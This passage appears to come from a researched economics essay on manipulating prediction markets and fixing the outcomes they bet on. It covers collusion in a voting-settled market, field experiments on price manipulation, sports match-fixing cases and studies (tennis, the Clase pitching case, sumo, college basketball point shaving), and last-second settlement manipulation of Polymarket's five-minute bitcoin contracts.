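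Two players, Alice and Bob, each receive a private signal, 0 or 1, about something like the quality of a product. In the first stage they can trade with an automated dealer whose opening price is 50 cents. Alice trades first and moves the price. Bob then either trades or stays out, and Alice knows only the probability that he will stay out. In the second stage both vote 0 or 1, and the contract pays the average vote in dollars. Bob votes his signal honestly if he stayed out, but any player who has traded chooses the vote that earns them more money.

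The dealer uses a proper scoring rule to pay each trader for improving the price. Under the quadratic rule, a trader earns the squared error of the old price minus the squared error of the new one. Suppose Alice raises the price to 75 cents. She now gains from a high outcome, so Bob can infer that she will vote 1. If he also votes 1, the contract pays a dollar, and he earns 0.25², or 6.25 cents, by moving the price to a dollar. If he votes 0, it pays 50 cents, and he earns the same 6.25 cents by moving the price back to 50 cents.

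At 75 cents, Bob has no reason to vote against Alice, and in equilibrium he votes with her. If she had moved the price to 80 cents, he would have earned 9 cents by voting against her and only 4 by voting with her, and she would have lost 9. So she stops at 75. Together they take 25 cents from the dealer, the most it can lose, with 18.75 going to Alice and 6.25 to Bob. They don't need to speak to each other, and Bob's signal doesn't affect his vote.

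The second kind of equilibrium arises when Bob is very likely to stay out. Alice then does best to forecast his honest vote, and she sets the price at the average vote she expects. If her signal gives her any information about his, an observer can infer her signal from her price, even if she votes dishonestly.

Even a small chance that Bob will trade is enough to produce collusion. If Alice thinks an honest Bob has a 75% chance of reporting 1, the informative equilibrium appears only when he stays out of the market more than about 95.4% of the time. The threshold is at least 80% under all three scoring rules that Chakraborty and Das examine. Alice loses little by stopping at 75 cents if Bob is honest, but going higher costs her a good deal if he trades.

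These results come from an extreme case in which two people decide the whole outcome. Adding honest voters who don't trade preserves both kinds of equilibrium but reduces each trader's influence over the outcome. A real example of voters who can also trade is Augur, a betting platform launched in the 2010s, where people called reporters vote on what happened and may also hold bets on the answer. A firm that wants honest information from such a market has a reason to keep most of the people who decide the outcome from trading.

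### The case that markets resist manipulation

Many economists are not very worried about manipulation, and they have good arguments, nearly all of which concern the price. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) goes furthest. It starts with a standard model in which informed traders profit from those who trade for other reasons, and adds a manipulator who wants the price near some target. If the other traders know roughly where she wants the price, they allow for it, and her average target has no effect. Their uncertainty about the target still affects the price, and more uncertainty can make the price more accurate on average.

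A price manipulator loses money to better-informed traders. Suppose she pushes a contract worth 50 cents up to 60. A trader who has paid 20 dollars for a study that reveals the true value can sell at 60 and recover the cost on 200 contracts. At a price of 51 cents, he would need to sell 2,000. Her losses therefore pay for other people's research. Hanson argues in *Rah Price Manipulators*, on Overcoming Bias, that wealthy manipulators with legislative agendas would be good for markets on climate change.

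Hanson, Oprea and Porter tested price manipulation in a laboratory in 2006. Their asset paid one of three amounts. Half the traders were told one of the two amounts it would not pay, and the rest were told the other, so their combined information revealed the payout. In some sessions, certain traders also earned more if the price was higher. These traders bid too much, but the others adjusted the prices at which they would trade, and prices were about as accurate as in sessions without manipulators. This supports the view that manipulation does little harm, which is weaker than the claim that it helps.

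Rhode and Strumpf (2006) tested manipulation in a real market in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*. During the 2000 presidential campaign, one of them made eleven planned trades on the Iowa Electronic Markets, using a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose the side. The trades came to 3,116 dollars, about 2% of the market's total volume. He traded late in the evening, when few people were watching and a false price was most likely to last. The trades raised returns by about 4% in the first half hour, but other traders undid half of that within two hours and all of it within twelve.

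Rhode and Strumpf also examined two suspected attacks on George W. Bush's price on the TradeSports exchange in 2004. On 15 October, a single trader's sales pushed the price from 54 points to 10 in about three minutes. Three minutes after the selling ended, the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. They estimate that buying the contracts back would have cost the trader over a tenth of the money put in. The attack may still have been cheap publicity, since it used about 20,000 dollars and drew wide press coverage, while a full-page advertisement in the *Wall Street Journal* cost 200,000.

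Newspapers reported 46 charges of manipulation, sham bets or bluffing in New York's election betting between 1880 and 1944, and nobody can now tell which were true. Prices in presidential races returned to their earlier range within days of an alleged manipulation. But when Rhode and Strumpf added state and city races, prices after alleged Democratic manipulation were still somewhat high five days later.

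### An experiment on 817 markets

A study of eleven trades in two linked markets can miss a small, lasting effect. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran a much larger test on Manifold, a platform where users bet with a currency they could turn into charitable donations. They randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. In one group they bought enough "yes" contracts to raise the price by 5 percentage points, in another they bought enough "no" contracts to lower it by 5, and they left the third alone. They bet once in each treated market between December 2023 and April 2024 and then tracked the prices.

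The random bets opened a gap of 10 points between the "yes" and "no" groups. The gap narrowed to 7.5 points after a week and 6.9 after a month. After 60 days it was still 5.6 points, more than half its original size. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that size across so many markets.

Markets with an above-median number of traders undid 33% of the push in a week, against 17% for the rest. Where the same question also appeared on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site, traders undid 47%, against 23% elsewhere, although that difference is only weakly significant. Rasooly and Rozzi explain these differences with a model in which traders learn partly from the price. Traders with no other source of information mistake a false price for real information and don't correct it. Similarly, in the agent-based simulation in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, how long a distortion lasts depends on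 how fast other traders learn and how much they follow one another.

Play money does not explain the result, which also held in a follow-up on 110 Manifold markets whose currency users could redeem for dollars. The researchers pushed prices up or down by 4 points. Other traders again reversed part of the push, possibly faster than before, but prices pushed toward "yes" stayed above those pushed toward "no" on all six days with full data.

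The two field experiments can be reconciled by differences in the markets and in the size of the price moves. Rhode and Strumpf attacked a presidential market with about a thousand active traders and plenty of outside polling. The average Manifold market in the main experiment had 27 traders when the bet arrived, and often there was no other published forecast to compare with. A 5-point move also looks plausible to other traders, whereas a 44-point fall in three minutes gives them an obvious reason to buy. It seems reasonable to trust large, closely watched markets to correct themselves, but not the thousands of small ones.

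Suspicion of manipulation can also do damage when prices are sound. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, had experimental subjects act as managers who could base decisions on a market price. When the managers suspected manipulation, they used the price too little and chose worse policies, even if nobody had manipulated the market.

### Why correction fails for a changed outcome

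This reassurance holds only if the manipulated price is wrong. If a manipulator pushes a contract from 50 to 60 cents and the true chance is still 50%, whoever sells to her at 60 earns 10 cents a contract on average. If she has raised the true chance to 60%, selling at 60 earns nothing on average, and traders can profit by buying alongside her while the price is still 50. Rivals who discover what she has done will therefore push the price towards 60, and she can sell to them if she doesn't want to wait for settlement. Their buying hurts her only if it starts before she has finished buying.

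Outcome manipulation also reverses the subsidy for research that Hanson and Oprea describe, because an outcome manipulator takes money from informed traders, whereas a price manipulator pays them. Suppose a trader's study correctly shows that events of a certain kind happen 5% of the time if left alone. She sells contracts at 8 cents and expects to make 3 cents on each. If somebody has fixed the outcome in one of twenty such markets, raising the chance there to 80%, the average chance across all twenty is 8.75%, and she loses an average of 0.75 cents a contract because her study didn't account for a fixer. Markets that people suspect of being fixed should therefore attract less research.

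The experiments could not have detected a trader changing the outcome itself. Rhode and Strumpf define an attack as a trade that has no basis in anything affecting the contract's value, and both field experiments judged manipulation by whether the price returned to its earlier level. If a trader successfully fixed the outcome, the price would correctly stay at its new level, and the change would look like a response to news. In Chakraborty and Das's collusive equilibrium, the final price matches the outcome exactly whenever Bob trades, so a test of accuracy would find no error in those cases.

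Rivals have some defences. If the manipulator has falsified the record and left the event alone, the losing side gains by exposing her before the exchange pays out. The traders opposite the 15 April bettor in Paris had 21,517 dollars at stake on the reading, so they had good reason to challenge it, but only if the exchange would correct the result. When the record is a traded price, as in Polymarket's bitcoin contracts, other traders can profit by pushing the price back before the window closes. They may not have time, since some of those windows last five minutes and the Iowa traders took two hours to undo half of a push.

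To counter a change to the event itself, a rival has to push the other way, which requires both a stake and some means of acting. In the top row of the table, the pessimist spends 2.25 dollars and cancels three-fifths of the optimist's push. Someone betting on a tennis match from home has a stake but can't push back, because only the players and officials can change the result.

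## What it costs to fix a sporting result, and how fixing shows

A bettor can pay a player to change the result of a tennis match. The bribe becomes part of k, the cost of acting. Its size depends mostly on how much the fix would hurt the player's chances of winning, what she earns, and how likely she thinks she is to get caught. Sport is a good place to estimate these terms because results are public, salaries often are, and prosecutors sometimes publish the size of a bribe.

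### What makes a fix cheap

Fixing costs less when one person controls the event. In tennis only one player has to act, as Lewis, Wilkinson and Henzelin (2018) point out in *Independent Review of Integrity in Tennis*, which the sport's governing bodies commissioned in 2016. A bettor who needs five basketball players has to pay five bribes. If each player he approaches has a 10% chance of going to the authorities, his risk of being reported rises from 10% with one player to 41% with five. Officials can act alone too. Tim Donaghy, an NBA referee, pleaded guilty to gambling charges after betting on games he officiated (The Daily Pennsylvanian, *NBA ref racism brought to light*, 2007).

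A fix is also cheap when the event being bet on barely affects who wins. Basketball bookmakers quote a point spread, roughly the margin by which they expect the favourite to win, and a bet on the underdog pays if the favourite wins by less. A team favoured by 14 points can win by 8, and everyone who backed the underdog collects. Holding the margin down for money is called point shaving. Stevin Smith, a guard at the centre of a 1994 scandal at Arizona State, shaved points by letting up on defence, according to Sports Illustrated's *Shaving Lather* (2006). He avoided wild passes and terrible shots because people look for those.

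Tennis offers the same opportunity, since a player can drop a set and still win the match. Lewis and colleagues also worry about matches that a player already plans to lose, perhaps to rest or to catch a flight. A bribe is almost free money to that player. The bettor who pays it is buying inside information, because the payment doesn't change the result.

Low pay can also make a bribe worth the risk. Lewis and colleagues found that only the top 250 to 350 players, out of about 14,000 nominal professionals, earn enough to break even. Lewis told reporters that this meant 250 women and 350 men, before coaching costs, according to The42, an Irish sports site. Together they make up about 4% of the total. If a low-ranked player values the rest of her career at $20,000 and puts the chance of a ban at 5%, her expected loss is $1,000, so a $2,000 bribe leaves her ahead. For a player with $2.5 million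 still to earn, the same 5% chance means an expected loss of $125,000.

Low pay makes players cheaper to bribe, but a fixer must also be able to bet enough to recover the bribe. In 2011, the International Tennis Federation agreed to sell live scores to Sportradar, a company that supplies data to bookmakers. The deal opened tens of thousands of matches at the lowest level of the sport to betting, so more money could be bet on the players who were cheapest to bribe.

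Lewis and colleagues drew on interviews with over 100 players, more than 3,200 survey responses and the files of the Tennis Integrity Unit, the sport's own investigators. They judged the problem "very significant" at the lower and middle levels of tennis, worse at tournaments with $15,000 in prize money than at those with $25,000, and worse among men than women. They found no widespread problem on the main tours or at the Grand Slams. The break-even formula predicts this pattern, but the pattern doesn't isolate the effect of pay, because small tournaments also have fewer spectators, weaker security and less press attention, all of which lower the chance of getting caught.

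### Counting the cases

Counts of known cases are a poor guide to how much fixing goes on. The Tennis Integrity Unit brought 62 prosecutions between 2009 and December 2018, and 59 succeeded. Twenty-three of the successes came in the eight months after Lewis and colleagues published an interim report criticising the unit as understaffed and too cautious. The other 36 had taken more than nine years. The monthly rate rose about ninefold, probably because investigators became busier, since players almost certainly did not start fixing nine times as many matches.

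The same caution applies to recent reassurances from monitors. In 2026 Sportradar, which also watches betting markets for signs of fixing, described corruption cases as moving towards "containment". The NCAA, which runs American college sport, said it had seen no suspicious betting on men's basketball that season. InGame, a betting news site, reports both statements alongside a criminal case over rigged college games from the two previous seasons. Jalen Smith, an alleged fixer in that case, pleaded guilty in March. The latest season may have been clean, but any fixed games may also take two years to come to light.

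### The price of one pitch

On 7 December 2026, a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted Emmanuel Clase, a star relief pitcher for baseball's Cleveland Guardians, of conspiring with gamblers to rig his pitches. He was guilty on all four counts: two of wire fraud conspiracy, one of conspiring to influence sporting contests by bribery, and one of money laundering conspiracy. The jury convicted his teammate Luis Ortiz only of money laundering conspiracy and acquitted him of the other three charges, according to Associated Press' *Guardians pitchers Clase, Ortiz convicted in gambling conspiracy* (2026).

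Gamblers could bet on the speed and type of a single pitch, or on whether it would be a ball (a pitch outside the strike zone that the batter doesn't swing at). In *Two Current Major League Baseball Players Charged in Sports Betting* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, 2025), prosecutors alleged that from May 2023 Clase agreed with bettors in advance on pitches he would throw, sometimes during games, and threw many of them into the dirt to make sure they counted as balls. They put the bettors' winnings at at least $400,000 on Clase's pitches and $60,000 on Ortiz's.

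According to the indictment, the bettors agreed to pay Ortiz $5,000 for pitching a ball on 15 June 2025 and Clase another $5,000 for arranging it. The price rose to $7,000 each for a second pitch on 27 June. Before that game, Clase withdrew $50,000 in cash and gave $15,000 to a bettor, who put it on Ortiz's pitch. The jury acquitted Ortiz of the bribery conspiracy, so the claim that he sold the two pitches remains an allegation.

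Unlike the long shot in Paris, a bet that one of these pitches would be a ball had a fair chance of winning without a fix. Figures in Defector's *What's One Rigged Pitch?* show that between 36% and 44% of Clase's first pitches to the opening batter of an inning were balls in each season from 2023 to 2025. A pitcher who aims at the dirt can raise that to nearly 100%, a capability of about 0.6. He can't guarantee a ball, because the batter may swing. Andy Pages swung at a bad pitch and ruined a bet that required eight separate outcomes.

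A rigged pitch does the team very little harm. In June 2023, Clase opened an inning with a ball to Ryan Jeffers that the indictment lists as rigged, then struck Jeffers out, retired the next two batters and completed the win.

Bribes were the bettors' main expense. Defector reports that two bettors put $13,000 on the 15 June pitch and won $26,000. After $10,000 in bribes they kept $16,000, or $3,000 if the $26,000 included their original stake. At the lower figure, a 3% chance of a penalty worth $100,000 would have cancelled the expected profit. Bettors won more on some of the 2023 pitches, taking in $27,000, $38,000 and $58,000.

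### Why would a well-paid player do it?

Clase had a five-year, $20 million contract, or about $4 million a year. If getting caught cost him only one year's pay, a $5,000 bribe was worth taking only if the chance of detection was below 1 in 800. Even if he had kept all $58,000 from the most profitable of those pitches, the chance would have had to be below 1 in 69. These figures leave out prison, which could have been up to 20 years on each of three counts and five on the fourth. They also leave out pay from any later contract, and Clase was only 27 when prosecutors charged him.

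The actual risk was far higher than 1 in 800. Prosecutors accused Clase of rigging 18 pitches, and the first public sign of trouble was an alert on two of Ortiz's, so the scheme lasted about 20 known pitches. Even if the true number was 200, the risk was about 1 in 200 per pitch. At that risk, the expected loss from forfeiting a year's pay was $20,000 a pitch, four times the bribe. A risk-neutral player who knew the odds and cared only about money would have refused.

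The formula can still describe his choice if he misjudged the odds of being caught. Two years without trouble are weak evidence that nobody is watching, though they could persuade a player of it. If each rigged pitch has a 5% chance of being detected, a player has about a 40% chance of getting through 18 of them unnoticed.

Defector columnist Kathryn Xu finds the logic easy to follow because a very good pitcher can help somebody out with a single pitch and do almost no harm to his team. That doesn't explain why Clase would risk $4 million a year. He may also have wanted something other than money. Prosecutors said that he sometimes funded the bets himself, and an FBI official spoke of an "inner circle" cashing in. Doing a favour for friends would count as psychic income in Becker's model. But this is guesswork, and a model that can include unmeasured benefits can explain almost any choice.

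The simple calculation is better at predicting which event people will fix than who will fix it. Clase's pitches fit it well, since he alone controlled them and they hardly affected the game, but Clase himself does not. Economists have used high pay as an argument against suspecting professionals. *A case study in sports law analytics*, a review of research on point shaving, recounts Borghesi's view that top basketball and football players would not risk their careers for small sums, and Gibbs's reply that marginal or ageing players might. Clase was neither marginal nor ageing, and in 2024 he came third in the voting for his league's best pitcher.

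### A fix that the game doesn't reveal

Bo Naylor caught seven of the 18 pitches and testified that nothing about them was unusual, according to Defector's *Emmanuel Clase And Luis Ortiz's Guilty Verdict Doesn't Solve Anything* (2026). Most were sliders low and away from the batter, as the scouting report called for.

Fixing is hard to detect from statistics, too. If Clase was rigging the first pitch of an inning, he should have thrown more balls there than on his first pitches to later batters. In 2025 he did, by 44.2% to 34.6%. In 2023, when prosecutors say the scheme began, the figures were 41.2% and 41.0%. A pitcher who opens 70 innings in a season and rigs the first pitch in five of them adds about three balls to the roughly 28 he would have thrown anyway, but luck alone commonly moves that total by four in either direction.

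The bets were easier to spot. A betting-integrity firm, which looks for odd wagers on behalf of bookmakers and leagues, flagged the bets on Ortiz's two pitches. But prosecutors say bets on Clase's pitches had been winning for two years before any public alert, so monitoring bets also misses some fixes. The league has since agreed with its betting partners to cap pitch bets at $200.

### Sumo wrestlers one win short

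Large sets of results can reveal fixing that no single contest would. The best-known example, from Japanese sumo, involves no bets. *Winning Isn't Everything* (Duggan and Levitt, 2002) covers over 32,000 bouts, nearly every one fought in the sport's top ranks between January 1989 and January 2000.

Each wrestler in a sumo tournament has 15 bouts, and he rises in the rankings if he wins at least eight and falls if he doesn't. An ordinary win is worth about three places, but the eighth is worth about eleven. Duggan and Levitt put the value of one place at roughly $3,000 a year, so the eighth win is worth about $33,000 to a wrestler who has seven, while losing the bout might cost his opponent about $9,000. If the bout is otherwise even, fixing it raises the first wrestler's chance of winning from one half to one. He gains $16,500 on average and his opponent gives up $4,500, so both come out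 ahead if he pays his opponent an amount between the two.

If all wrestlers were equally good and every bout were honest, 19.6% of wrestlers would finish with eight wins and 19.6% with seven. Instead, 26.0% finished with eight and only 12.2% with seven. On the last day, wrestlers who needed one more win to reach eight won about 25 percentage points more often than expected. The excess was about 15 points one day earlier, 11 two days earlier, and 5 three days earlier. If fixing explains the whole excess, about half of these final-day bouts were fixed.

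But a wrestler with more to gain may just try harder, so Duggan and Levitt looked for cases where effort and fixing would produce different results.

The most telling evidence comes from later bouts between the same two men. A wrestler who had won when he needed the win was about 10 percentage points less likely than usual to win his next bout against that opponent, and his results returned to normal in the meeting after that. Wrestlers who had lost when they needed the win showed no such dip. Extra effort in one tournament wouldn't give a wrestler a reason to lose to the same man in the next, but owing him a win would. The later losses offset only about two-thirds of the extra wins, so if the bouts were fixed, some of the debt was probably settled in another way. There were rumours of cash payments, but Duggan and Levitt had no evidence of them.

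The opponent's incentives mattered too. The wrestler who needed the win lost his advantage when his opponent was in the running for one of the tournament's special prizes. The advantage also disappeared in three tournaments held while the press was covering allegations of fixing. A higher chance of detection should have this effect, but three tournaments is a small sample, and in one of the three versions of the analysis the difference could be due to chance.

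Finally, two former wrestlers had publicly named 29 men as corrupt and 14 as clean. When two of the supposedly corrupt men met and one needed the win, his win rate was 26 percentage points higher than when the same pair met with nothing special at stake. Bouts involving a wrestler named as clean showed no significant increase. All of this is hard to explain by effort alone, and the case for widespread fixing in sumo during the 1990s seems very strong, even though the sport had disciplined nobody when the paper appeared.

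### Point shaving in college basketball

In *Point Shaving*, Wolfers (2006) looked for a similar trace in 44,120 college basketball games between 1989 and 2005. College players were a plausible target because they were unpaid, and those on a strong team could shave points without losing the game.

The point spread is a good forecast of the average margin, so Wolfers assumed that favourites playing honestly would win by slightly less than the spread as often as by slightly more. For a team favoured by 14 points, he compared how often it won by 1 to 13 points with how often it won by 15 to 27. Point shaving should move games from the higher range to the lower one.

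Berkowitz, Depken and Gandar (2016), in *Is Point Shaving In College Basketball Widespread?*, explain how Wolfers estimated the extent of point shaving. Among teams favoured by 12 points or more, 46.2% of games fell in the lower band and 40.7% in the upper, a gap of 5.5 percentage points. Without fixing, the two shares should have been about equal, so roughly 3% of these games had moved from the upper band to the lower. About half of the bribed teams would have missed the spread anyway, so their games wouldn't be included in that 3%. Wolfers therefore doubled the figure and concluded that players had agreed to shave points in about 6% of games with a strong favourite. That is about 1% of all games, or roughly 500 over the period.

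Newspapers across the country covered the finding. Wolfers himself was more careful than some of the coverage and called it "prima facie" evidence.

### The innocent explanation

Bernhardt and Heston (2010), in *Point Shaving in College Basketball*, found the same lopsided margins in games where point shaving was implausible. The University of Illinois' *Researchers dispute study pointing to college basketball point shaving* describes the tests in an earlier version of their paper.

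Bernhardt and Heston first looked at how the spread moved before each game. Gamblers who have bribed a favourite will bet on the underdog, and their money should narrow the spread. If fixing caused the lopsided margins, they should be concentrated in games where the spread narrowed. Bernhardt and Heston compared 4,350 games in which the spread widened with 4,956 in which it narrowed or stayed the same, and found very similar patterns in both groups.

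Careful fixers might bet too little to move the spread, so a further test covered games between minor teams for which Las Vegas offered no spread. It used forecasts calculated from published ratings of team strength and adjusted for home advantage. Favourites again won by a little less than the forecast more often than by a little more, even though there was little reason to fix games that hardly anyone could have bet on.

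Their explanation is that teams play to win rather than to maximise the margin. A team that leads by a few points near the end holds on to the ball, which leaves both sides fewer chances to score. A favourite expected to win by 14 but leading by 8 will run down the clock and win by 8. A team that leads by 25 has no need to stall, so huge wins still happen. Wins therefore cluster just below the spread, with a long tail of very large ones.

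In *Do basketball scoring patterns reflect illegal point shaving or optimal in-game adjustments?*, Gregory (2018) tested this idea directly. He built a model of teams that care only about winning, fitted it to the first halves of real games, and used it to simulate second halves. In his estimates, slowing the game down hurts a leading team less than hurrying hurts a trailing one, so leaders adjust more and big leads tend to shrink. He then ran Wolfers's test on the simulated games. The test indicated about as much point shaving as Wolfers had reported, even though the model allowed no cheating.

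Berkowitz and colleagues checked 21,190 games from six later seasons and found a gap of 5.48 points, almost exactly Wolfers's figure. A feature of the game seems a more natural explanation for such a steady gap than corruption, though corruption could also have stayed that steady. Part of the gap comes from overtime. Basketball games can't end in a tie, and all 69 strong favourites who won in overtime finished below the spread. Removing overtime games cut the gap to 4.06 points. The gap among strong favourites was no longer significant when Berkowitz and colleagues measured it against the spreads that bookmakers set at half-time for the second half alone, which means bettors already expected most of what Wolfers had found suspicious.

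Some evidence still supports Wolfers. *Failing to Cover* (Diemer and Leeds, 2013) found two peaks in the distribution of results, one on each side of the honest outcome, which would fit favourites who win by too little and underdogs who lose by too much. The pattern was missing from the end-of-season NCAA tournament, where players care most and far more people watch. Leading teams innocently running down the clock would not easily explain this difference, since they do so in tournaments too. But the tournament has only a few dozen games a year, and *A case study in sports law analytics* concludes that ordinary attempts to win can largely account for Diemer and Leeds's results.

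Borghesi found the same lopsided margins in professional basketball and football, and took this as a sign that the pattern was innocent, because such well-paid players were unlikely to cheat. Clase's conviction weakens that inference. The evidence from games without a betting market and from Gregory's simulation doesn't depend on it, and is enough to make Wolfers's 6% look like a large overestimate.

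### False alarms and missed fixes

Both the sumo and the basketball studies began with a pattern that fixing would produce. Duggan and Levitt then tested their pattern against the obvious rival explanation. Wolfers's estimate rested on a false assumption about honest games. Detecting manipulation from results alone requires knowing what results look like without it, and people who play to win may also produce odd-looking results.

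Even an accurate test raises many false alarms when fixing is rare. Suppose fixers rig one game in 1,000, and a test catches every rigged game but also flags 5% of honest ones. Among 100,000 games, it flags all 100 rigged ones and 4,995 honest ones, so about 2% of the games it flags are rigged. A league could reasonably use such a test to decide which betting accounts to examine, but punishing players on that basis would be reckless.

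None of this shows that any particular game was clean. After the FBI arrested more than 30 people in a gambling investigation in October 2025, Heston repeated his view that individual incidents don't reflect widespread corruption (University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business, *Past Study on Point Shaving Gives Context to FBI Gambling Probe*, 2025). He is probably right about the scale. But a dozen rigged games would be only a third of 1% of the about 3,500 games a season in Berkowitz and colleagues' sample, so they would barely change percentages like those in the basketball dispute.

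## Moving a market price to win a contract settled on it

Anyone can move a market price a little by buying or selling, so a trader with a contract on the price of bitcoin needs nobody's help, whereas a tennis fixer has to find a player who will take a bribe. The trader's cost of acting, k, is whatever she loses on the trade she makes to move the price.

A futures contract commits one side to deliver something, say wheat, at a fixed price on a later date. Traders who held many such contracts could once corner the market by buying up most of the available wheat, then demanding a high price from the sellers who still had to deliver it. Many futures now settle in cash, so the losing side just pays the difference between the agreed price and the market price. Kumar and Seppi (1990) showed that cash settlement prevents corners but allows another kind of manipulation, in which a trader with no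 special information takes a position in the futures, trades the asset itself to shift the settlement price, and still profits on average.

### How hard to push

Suppose a trader holds N contracts that each pay the price of some asset at settlement. If each unit of the asset she buys raises that price by λ dollars, then buying x units just before settlement raises it by λx dollars and adds Nλx dollars to the value of her contracts.

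She overpays for the asset. The first unit costs almost nothing extra and the last costs λx extra, so the average is λx/2 and the total is λx²/2. If the price drops back after settlement, she loses all of that when she sells. Her profit is

Nλx − λx²/2

One more unit adds Nλ to the gain and λx to the cost, so she should keep buying until x equals N. Her profit is then λN²/2.

With a λ of 1 cent and 1,000 contracts, she buys 1,000 units and raises the price by 10 dollars. She gains 10,000 dollars on her contracts and loses 5,000 on the asset, for a profit of 5,000. With 2,000 contracts, her profit would be 20,000. Profit grows with the square of the stake because a larger stake also makes it worthwhile to move the price further. In the earlier 2-cent example, the intervener could raise the chance only to 80%, however much she had bet.

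Penalties also work less well here. An expected penalty of $2,500 gives a break-even stake of about 707 contracts. Doubling the penalty raises that stake only to 1,000, whereas it nearly doubled the stake in the 2-cent example.

This simple model assumes that the price rises in a straight line as she buys, falls back completely before she sells, and doesn't move when she sells. If her sales push the price down as much as her purchases pushed it up, the cost doubles, she buys only N/2 units, and her profit halves to λN²/4, which still grows with the square of the stake.

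The model also leaves out fees, traders who would sell to her during the push, and the possibility that others anticipate it. Kumar and Seppi found that profits from manipulation fall to zero as the number of manipulators grows, although the effect on market liquidity remains. Zhang (2019), in *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets*, studied traders who hedge with cash-settled contracts and can all distort the settlement price. In equilibrium, their manipulation can leave all of them worse off.

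### All-or-nothing contracts

Polymarket's bitcoin contracts pay a dollar or nothing, so moving the price gains the trader nothing unless it crosses the contract's threshold. If the price is a distance g on the wrong side and each unit she buys moves it by λ, she has to buy g/λ units and overpays by g²/(2λ). If she holds N contracts that would otherwise expire worthless, moving the price across the threshold gains her N dollars. She can expect to profit if N is larger than g²/(2λ) plus the expected penalty.

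If every million dollars of purchases raises bitcoin's price by 3 basis points (hundredths of a percent), closing a gap of 3 basis points takes a million dollars of purchases at an average markup of 1.5 basis points, which costs $150. Closing a gap of 9 basis points takes $3 million of purchases and costs $1,350. A trader with 1,000 losing contracts and no penalty to fear would pay to close the smaller gap but not the larger one.

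Cheap opportunities to change the outcome are most common in short contracts, because bitcoin has had little time to move away from the price that decides the contract. Its median five-minute move in early 2026 was only 6.6 basis points.

### Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin contract

In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, most recently revised in November 2026, David Dai, Ruizhe Jia and Shihao Yu looked for traders who moved bitcoin's price to win contracts on Polymarket. Every five minutes, day and night, Polymarket opens a new contract on whether bitcoin will finish above or below its starting price. It settles these contracts using Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges.

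Dai and colleagues tracked trading on Binance, the largest of those exchanges. Its price finished on the same side of the line as the official result about 85% of the time, and always did once bitcoin had moved more than about 13 basis points. Binance's price was also usually about 2.5 basis points above Chainlink's, so a trader pushing bitcoin up had to push Binance's price slightly past the line.

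Trading in the contract began on 12 February 2026. Dai and colleagues compared the next 56 days with 100 days in 2025, before Polymarket offered any contract of this design. They divided each five-minute cycle into ten-second slices and measured the net order flow, the gap between aggressive buying and aggressive selling, in each. In the last slice, net order flow relative to the first 250 seconds was about 50% higher than before the launch. Price moves in that slice were 15% larger.

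About a tenth of the price move in the last slice then reversed within ten seconds, which did not happen before the launch. Real news about bitcoin should change its price permanently, so a reversal suggests that somebody was trading for another reason.

The extra trading was also heavier when it could change the result. In about 6% of cycles, the contract was still trading between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the close. Order flow jumped about 3.9 times as much in these cycles as in the rest, and a quarter of the price move reversed. News about bitcoin is an unlikely explanation, because there is no obvious reason for it to arrive just when a Polymarket bet is close.

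Dealers on Polymarket seem to have been wary of near-even closes, when about 64% fewer contracts were on offer near the current price, after adjusting for the usual pattern. They may have expected someone to push the settlement price, but a contract at even odds with ten seconds left is risky to trade anyway.

### Overturning a near-certain bet

To find individual cases of manipulation, Dai and colleagues compared net order flow in the last ten seconds of each cycle with a typical earlier slice of the same cycle. They labelled the top tenth by this measure, 1,613 cycles, as manipulated. In these cycles, net flow averaged 1.7 million dollars in the last ten seconds, against 18,000 in a typical earlier slice. About 56% of the labelled cycles fell overnight, compared with 40% of normal cycles, and 44% fell on weekends, compared with 27%. Markets are thin at those times, so the same amount of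 money moves the price further.

In 304 manipulated cycles, the late trading ran against a side whose market price had just implied at least a 90% chance of winning. That side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% for such favourites in normal cycles. Among contracts near even odds, the less favoured side won 65% of the time when the late trading backed it, compared with 41% in normal cycles.

The jump from 1% to 34% probably overstates the effect of manipulation. The label covers any burst of one-sided trading, and news in the last ten seconds would also cause a burst and make a favourite lose. Dai and colleagues likewise note that large flows accompany news in their later data. The reversals and the concentration in near-even cycles are better evidence that some of these bursts were deliberate.

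### Who gained and who paid

Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, so anyone can work out what each wallet won or lost. Dai and colleagues classed a wallet as a manipulator if it had traded in at least five manipulated cycles and made at least $2,000 across them. Of about 243,000 wallets, 821 qualified. They made $8.2 million in the manipulated cycles and only about $90,000 in the normal ones, although there were nine times as many normal cycles. In the manipulated cycles, ordinary traders lost $7.6 million and dealers lost $0.6 million. With looser or stricter cut-offs, the manipulators' gain ranged from $4.1 million to $10 million.

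These gains come to about 5,100 dollars per manipulated cycle, for 1.7 million dollars of bitcoin trading. The trader keeps the bitcoin she buys, so she loses only what she overpays and the fees, and she can lose up to 0.3% of the 1.7 million and still break even. The 8.2 million doesn't subtract those losses or Polymarket's fees, so it is an upper estimate of what these wallets earned from pushing the price. The data also don't link Polymarket wallets to Binance accounts, and nobody outside the exchanges can check whether the winners placed the Binance orders.

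A bettor can lose money because of manipulation without trading with a manipulator. In the theoretical model that accompanies the data, bitcoin dealers can't distinguish a manipulator's late purchase from an informed trader's, so they raise the price less after either. Suppose bitcoin falls early in the window and an ordinary buyer makes a purchase near the close. Her purchase would bring the price back to the contract's threshold if there were no manipulators, but because dealers respond less, the price stays below it. In the paper's example, a contract that costs 50 cents pays out 47% of the time. Manipulation also makes bitcoin's own price less informative, whereas Hanson and Oprea found the opposite effect for manipulators who move only the price of a bet.

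Dealers' wariness also limits the manipulator. The more often she pushes up the price, the less dealers react to a late purchase, so in the model she does best by manipulating only some of the time.

### Does a longer contract help?

Polymarket had launched a fifteen-minute version of the contract in October 2025, with the same settlement rule. Before the five-minute contract was introduced, net order flow in the last ten seconds of the fifteen-minute one rose by only about 7%, and Dai and colleagues found no reversal linked to its settlement. They conclude that a longer contract largely removes the manipulation, because bitcoin's price has more time to move too far for a manipulator to push it back.

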